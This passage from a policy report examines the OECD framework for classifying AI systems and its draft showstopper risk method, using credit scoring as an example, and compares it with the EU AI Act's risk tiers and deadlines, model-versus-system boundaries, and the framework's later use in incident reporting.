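The OECD said in 2022 that the framework might need regular review, and it planned to refine the criteria by classifying real systems. It does not appear to have published a revised edition since. The framework's entry in the OECD's online policy navigator shows no later version, and the OECD's newer work on generative AI and agents has not taken the form of a new edition.

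The OECD adopted a new definition of an AI system in 2023, which it justified partly by the need to reflect generative AI. The classification framework still uses a version of the 2019 definition from which its expert group removed the word "decisions", arguing that only humans make actual decisions. The 2023 definition lists decisions among a system's outputs, so it no longer matches the framework.

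In February 2026 the OECD published a paper on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with some independence. The paper compares existing definitions and maps the features they mention to the OECD's definition of an AI system. This clarifies what people mean by an agent but does not add new levels for classifying one. The OECD has also introduced a trial set of AI capability indicators, which are separate from the framework.

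The existing criteria can describe some of what matters about agents. An assistant has low autonomy if it drafts an email for approval and high autonomy if it sends the email unprompted. But a single agent may do both, depending on the permissions its user has set, and the framework has no rule for choosing between the levels. The OECD did foresee part of the difficulty with groups of agents, warning that a composite AI, or linked network of agents, would have unpredictable limits and effects because no single developer can plan and test the whole network. That warning falls under the criterion on combined tasks and actions, which is in braces, meaning that an official with little information about a system may leave it blank.

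## Can a classification decide how strictly a system is regulated?

In its 2021 consultation draft, the OECD proposed a way to turn a completed classification into a risk level. Policymakers wanted to concentrate oversight on the AI systems that most needed it. The framework already covered most aspects of a system and its use, so the OECD expected the conversion to work "without requiring additional input".

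The method only separated the lowest level of risk from all higher levels. Any one of ten answers, which the OECD called "showstoppers", could by itself lift a system out of the lowest level. One was that the system performs a critical function. The other nine were direct and immediate risks to life and integrity, liberty, fair trial, freedom of thought, freedom of expression, education, free elections, health or housing. Most of the remaining answers counted towards a cumulative score. For example, effects on workers indicated higher risk, and anonymised data indicated lower risk.

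High autonomy did not by itself rule out a low-risk rating, so AlphaGo Zero could still count as low-risk. Discrimination and violations of privacy did not rule it out either, and only counted towards the score. The OECD left policymakers to weight the answers and choose the highest score that would still be low-risk. Until they did so, the method could rule out that a system was low-risk but could not confirm it.

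### Credit scoring under the draft

The draft also contained a classification of a credit-scoring system, though the OECD did not run it through the risk method. Doing so gives these results:

| Feature | OECD's answer in the 2021 draft | Effect on the risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Critical function | Yes | Rules out the lowest level |
| Fair trial and effective remedy | Depends on outcome | Rules it out if the risk is direct and immediate |
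| Education | Depends on outcome | Rules it out if the risk is direct and immediate |
| Housing | Depends on outcome | Rules it out if the risk is direct and immediate |
| Privacy, non-discrimination, property, income | Depends on outcome | Counts towards the score |

Classifying credit scoring as a critical function is enough to put it above the lowest level, and the OECD classified it that way in 2022. But CSET's experts had classified SCORE, the loan-rating system in their test, as non-critical. In the OECD's own survey, 26 people classified SCORE, and the OECD rated their agreement on this question as low, which means that no more than 66 percent gave the same answer.

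The survey asked whether disruption of the system would affect essential services, and for a bank's loan-scoring tool, both yes and no are defensible answers. If the tool fails, staff may be able to assess applications by hand, which suggests that it is not critical. Someone who thinks instead about what a loan means to an applicant will probably answer yes. Under the draft, this difference in interpretation could determine whether a regulator looked further at the system.

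For credit scoring, the other showstoppers might lead to the same result anyway. But the classification recorded only that effects on housing, for instance, depend on the outcome, while the risk method depended on whether the risk was direct and immediate. So even in the OECD's own example, an official has to go beyond the classification and judge how directly a refused loan threatens someone's home.

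Showstoppers also make false alarms more likely than missed dangers. Suppose a system is low-risk, and an official has a 10 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the ten questions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The real error rates are unknown, but even fairly reliable answers could send many low-risk systems for further review. A dangerous system would avoid review only if the official missed every showstopper that applied and the score was also low. This bias may be sensible for a first screening, but it makes the result a poor basis for imposing expensive duties.

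### From a score to a source of information

The final OECD framework has no scoring. The OECD wrote in 2022 that information from a classification could help assess risk when "augmented by information on governance and risk mitigation processes". It left the risk assessment method to a later phase and warned that the criteria might depend on one another, which would make them harder to add up.

Governance matters because two banks can use the same scoring system with very different results. One may test it for bias and let rejected applicants appeal to a person with the authority to overrule it, while the other does neither. The two banks would still give the same answers to most of the framework's questions.

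The framework also lacks a direct measure of harm. The OECD named three typical grounds for setting a risk level: how severe and probable the harm is, how many people it affects, and how much choice they have. The framework covers breadth of deployment and optionality, but none of its 37 criteria is a general scale of severity or probability. CSET's Frameworks A, B and C came closer, because their impact levels ranked harms by severity.

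### How the EU AI Act assigns obligations

The EU's AI Act ties regulation to classification more directly. It bans some practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency for certain others and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

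A bank therefore doesn't have to decide whether lending is a critical function, because legislators have already decided. It also matters little that a human makes the final decision, as with SCORE. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring normally does.

General-purpose models need different treatment because they have no single intended use. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. All providers of general-purpose models have duties such as documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training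 used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

Training compute is easier to establish than most of the OECD's criteria, at least for the company that trained the model. But it is only a proxy for capability, and it doesn't indicate how people will use the model. Anyone who builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model still has to meet the high-risk duties for that use.

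Many of these duties do not yet apply. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the EU Council had approved changes to the Act, which include later deadlines. As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
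| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most Annex III uses, including creditworthiness |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The delay for Annex III is 16 months. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties themselves, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, are unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers this a missed opportunity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only bought time. She is objecting to how strict the high-risk rules are, which is a political choice that no classification can settle. Legislators could tighten or loosen the duties and still keep credit scoring on the high-risk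 list.

The European Commission proposed the Act's four risk levels in April 2021, before the OECD opened the consultation on its draft framework in May, so they are not an application of that framework. The OECD's final text cites them as an example. The documented connection is between the two definitions of an AI system. Sun and colleagues show that the Act's definition converged with the OECD's revised one, and that the OECD prepared its revision with the Act in mind.

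There is little evidence on how consistently people apply the Act's categories. Schnitzer and colleagues studied industrial employees and found confusion about prohibited practices, but did not measure how many classifications were correct. A list of uses looks easier to apply than 37 criteria, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Where a model ends

Because the Act has separate rules for models and systems, companies need to know which one they are providing or changing. Sun and colleagues argue that the OECD's 2022 framework made this harder. In 2019 the OECD distinguished a model, which represents the system's environment, from the "operational logic" that turns inputs into outputs. The 2022 diagram has the label "AI model" where the operational logic had been, but the text still defines a model as a representation.

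For present-day systems built on neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose a simpler boundary between model and system. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture. The system is the model plus other components, including an interface that processes inputs and outputs. In a credit-scoring system, the part that calculates the score would be the model. The bank's rule for rejecting everyone below a certain score would belong to the system, so the bank could change the rule without changing the model.

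Two of their cases show why the boundary matters for responsibility:

- **AlienChat:** a Chinese court convicted the developers of this app of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, not the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added to the system had elicited the material.
- **ChatGPT in Italy:** the data protection authority banned the service in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. It lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, but the model may still have contained the data.

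The OECD did not write its definitions to determine how strictly a system is regulated. Sun and colleagues note that it deliberately left liability out of its explanation of the revised definition. A vague boundary does little damage in a voluntary framework, but it becomes a problem when similar terms in a law determine who has to comply.

Responsibility can also shift when a system's use changes. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. A classification made before the change would no longer identify the right duties or the company responsible for them.

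### Simple tiers or many dimensions

In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024) compare three ways to decide which systems need oversight. A Switch is a yes-or-no test of whether the rules apply. A Ladder ranks systems by risk, and a Matrix describes them on several dimensions. Their main example of a Matrix is the OECD framework. They interpret the proposed AI Act as a Switch followed by a Ladder, because its definition of AI determines which systems it covers and a system's risk level determines which requirements apply to it.

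The argument for a Matrix is that a risk level doesn't show what needs fixing. Two high-risk systems may need different remedies, one because its training data underrepresent some groups and the other because nobody can explain its output. Mökander and colleagues give the example of unfair decisions, which developers can address by correcting the data before training, changing how the model learns or adjusting its output afterwards. Each method requires different information about the system.

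But this detail takes time to collect, and some of it may soon be out of date. The dimensions also affect one another. Healthcare is a critical sector, for example, but a hospital's system for recording staff hours need not be critical, so an official who considered only the sector would get the wrong result.

Mökander and colleagues suggest that a governance framework could specify measures for every combination in a Matrix. This is feasible for Frameworks A, B and C, which have 9 or 12 combinations each. But 37 criteria would produce about 137 billion (2³⁷) combinations even if each had only two levels. A regulator would have to choose a few decisive features or combine the answers into a score.

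Ladders are easier to apply because many organisations already rank other risks this way. They also tend to last longer, since "serious potential for harm" means much the same whatever the technology. But someone has to assess the risk first, and managers have reasons to rate their own projects low. The Act's list limits this discretion for the uses it covers. A dangerous use may be missing from the list, although the Commission can add new ones.

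Mökander and colleagues compared the three approaches by reviewing literature and did not test whether people could apply them, so their ratings are reasoned judgements rather than measurements. They also set legal classification aside, noting that organisations can tolerate some ambiguity in their internal rules but that courts need to know exactly which systems a law covers. That need for precision favours a short list or a clear threshold for deciding whether a duty applies. A detailed description is more useful afterwards, when a regulator or company has to work out how to meet the duty.

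### Who has used the frameworks?

The documented uses of the OECD framework fit this supporting role. None of them involves an authority classifying systems with the whole framework as published.

The clearest outside use of the OECD framework is in the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Sun and colleagues, NIST adapted its lifecycle and dimensions from the OECD framework. It uses the dimensions to show which people are involved at each stage of a system's life. NIST's framework is voluntary and does not assign systems to risk levels.

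The evidence from the United Kingdom is weaker. The OECD has mentioned the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses health technologies, as an example of sector-specific work that its framework could support. That mention does not show that NICE or the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, used any of the framework's criteria.

CSET developed Frameworks A, B and C with the Department of Homeland Security, but there appears to be no public evidence that the department or any other federal agency later used them in its inventory. US federal guidance from 2025 instead uses what Mökander and colleagues call a Switch. Agencies are to identify "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

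The OECD itself has made the most extensive use of the framework, in a standard form for reporting incidents in which AI causes harm or could plausibly do so. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 candidate criteria from the classification framework, two collections of AI incidents and a portal on product recalls. They sorted these into eight groups, five of which come from the classification framework, and kept 29:

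| Group | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The three technical groups (data and input, AI model, and task and output) shrank from 30 criteria to 6, or 20 percent of the original number, compared with 40 percent for the other groups. Three of the six now cover whether the incident was linked to the training data, the model or the interaction of several AI systems, and no longer describe the system itself. The other three cover usage rights, tasks and autonomy.

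Technical details may still be useful for regulation. Perset and colleagues wanted a form that anyone could complete, including people with no access to the system's developer. They kept ten criteria because these appeared in at least three of the four sources, and added 19 that they considered important. Feedback from policymakers and experts also influenced the selection, according to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

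Some of the changes address gaps in the original framework. The form has a mandatory question on severity, with levels from "hazard" to "disaster". Another question covers a system's maximum autonomy, so the answer is clear for an assistant that sends some emails unprompted and submits others for approval.

In 2022 the OECD planned to use evidence from incidents to calibrate its risk criteria. This evidence could help policymakers decide how much weight to give each answer, a question the 2021 draft left to them. But incident reports would need to record the features of the systems involved, and every criterion in the five groups from the classification framework is optional. Researchers would also need data on similar systems that caused no harm, because a feature that is common in incident reports may simply be common in AI systems.
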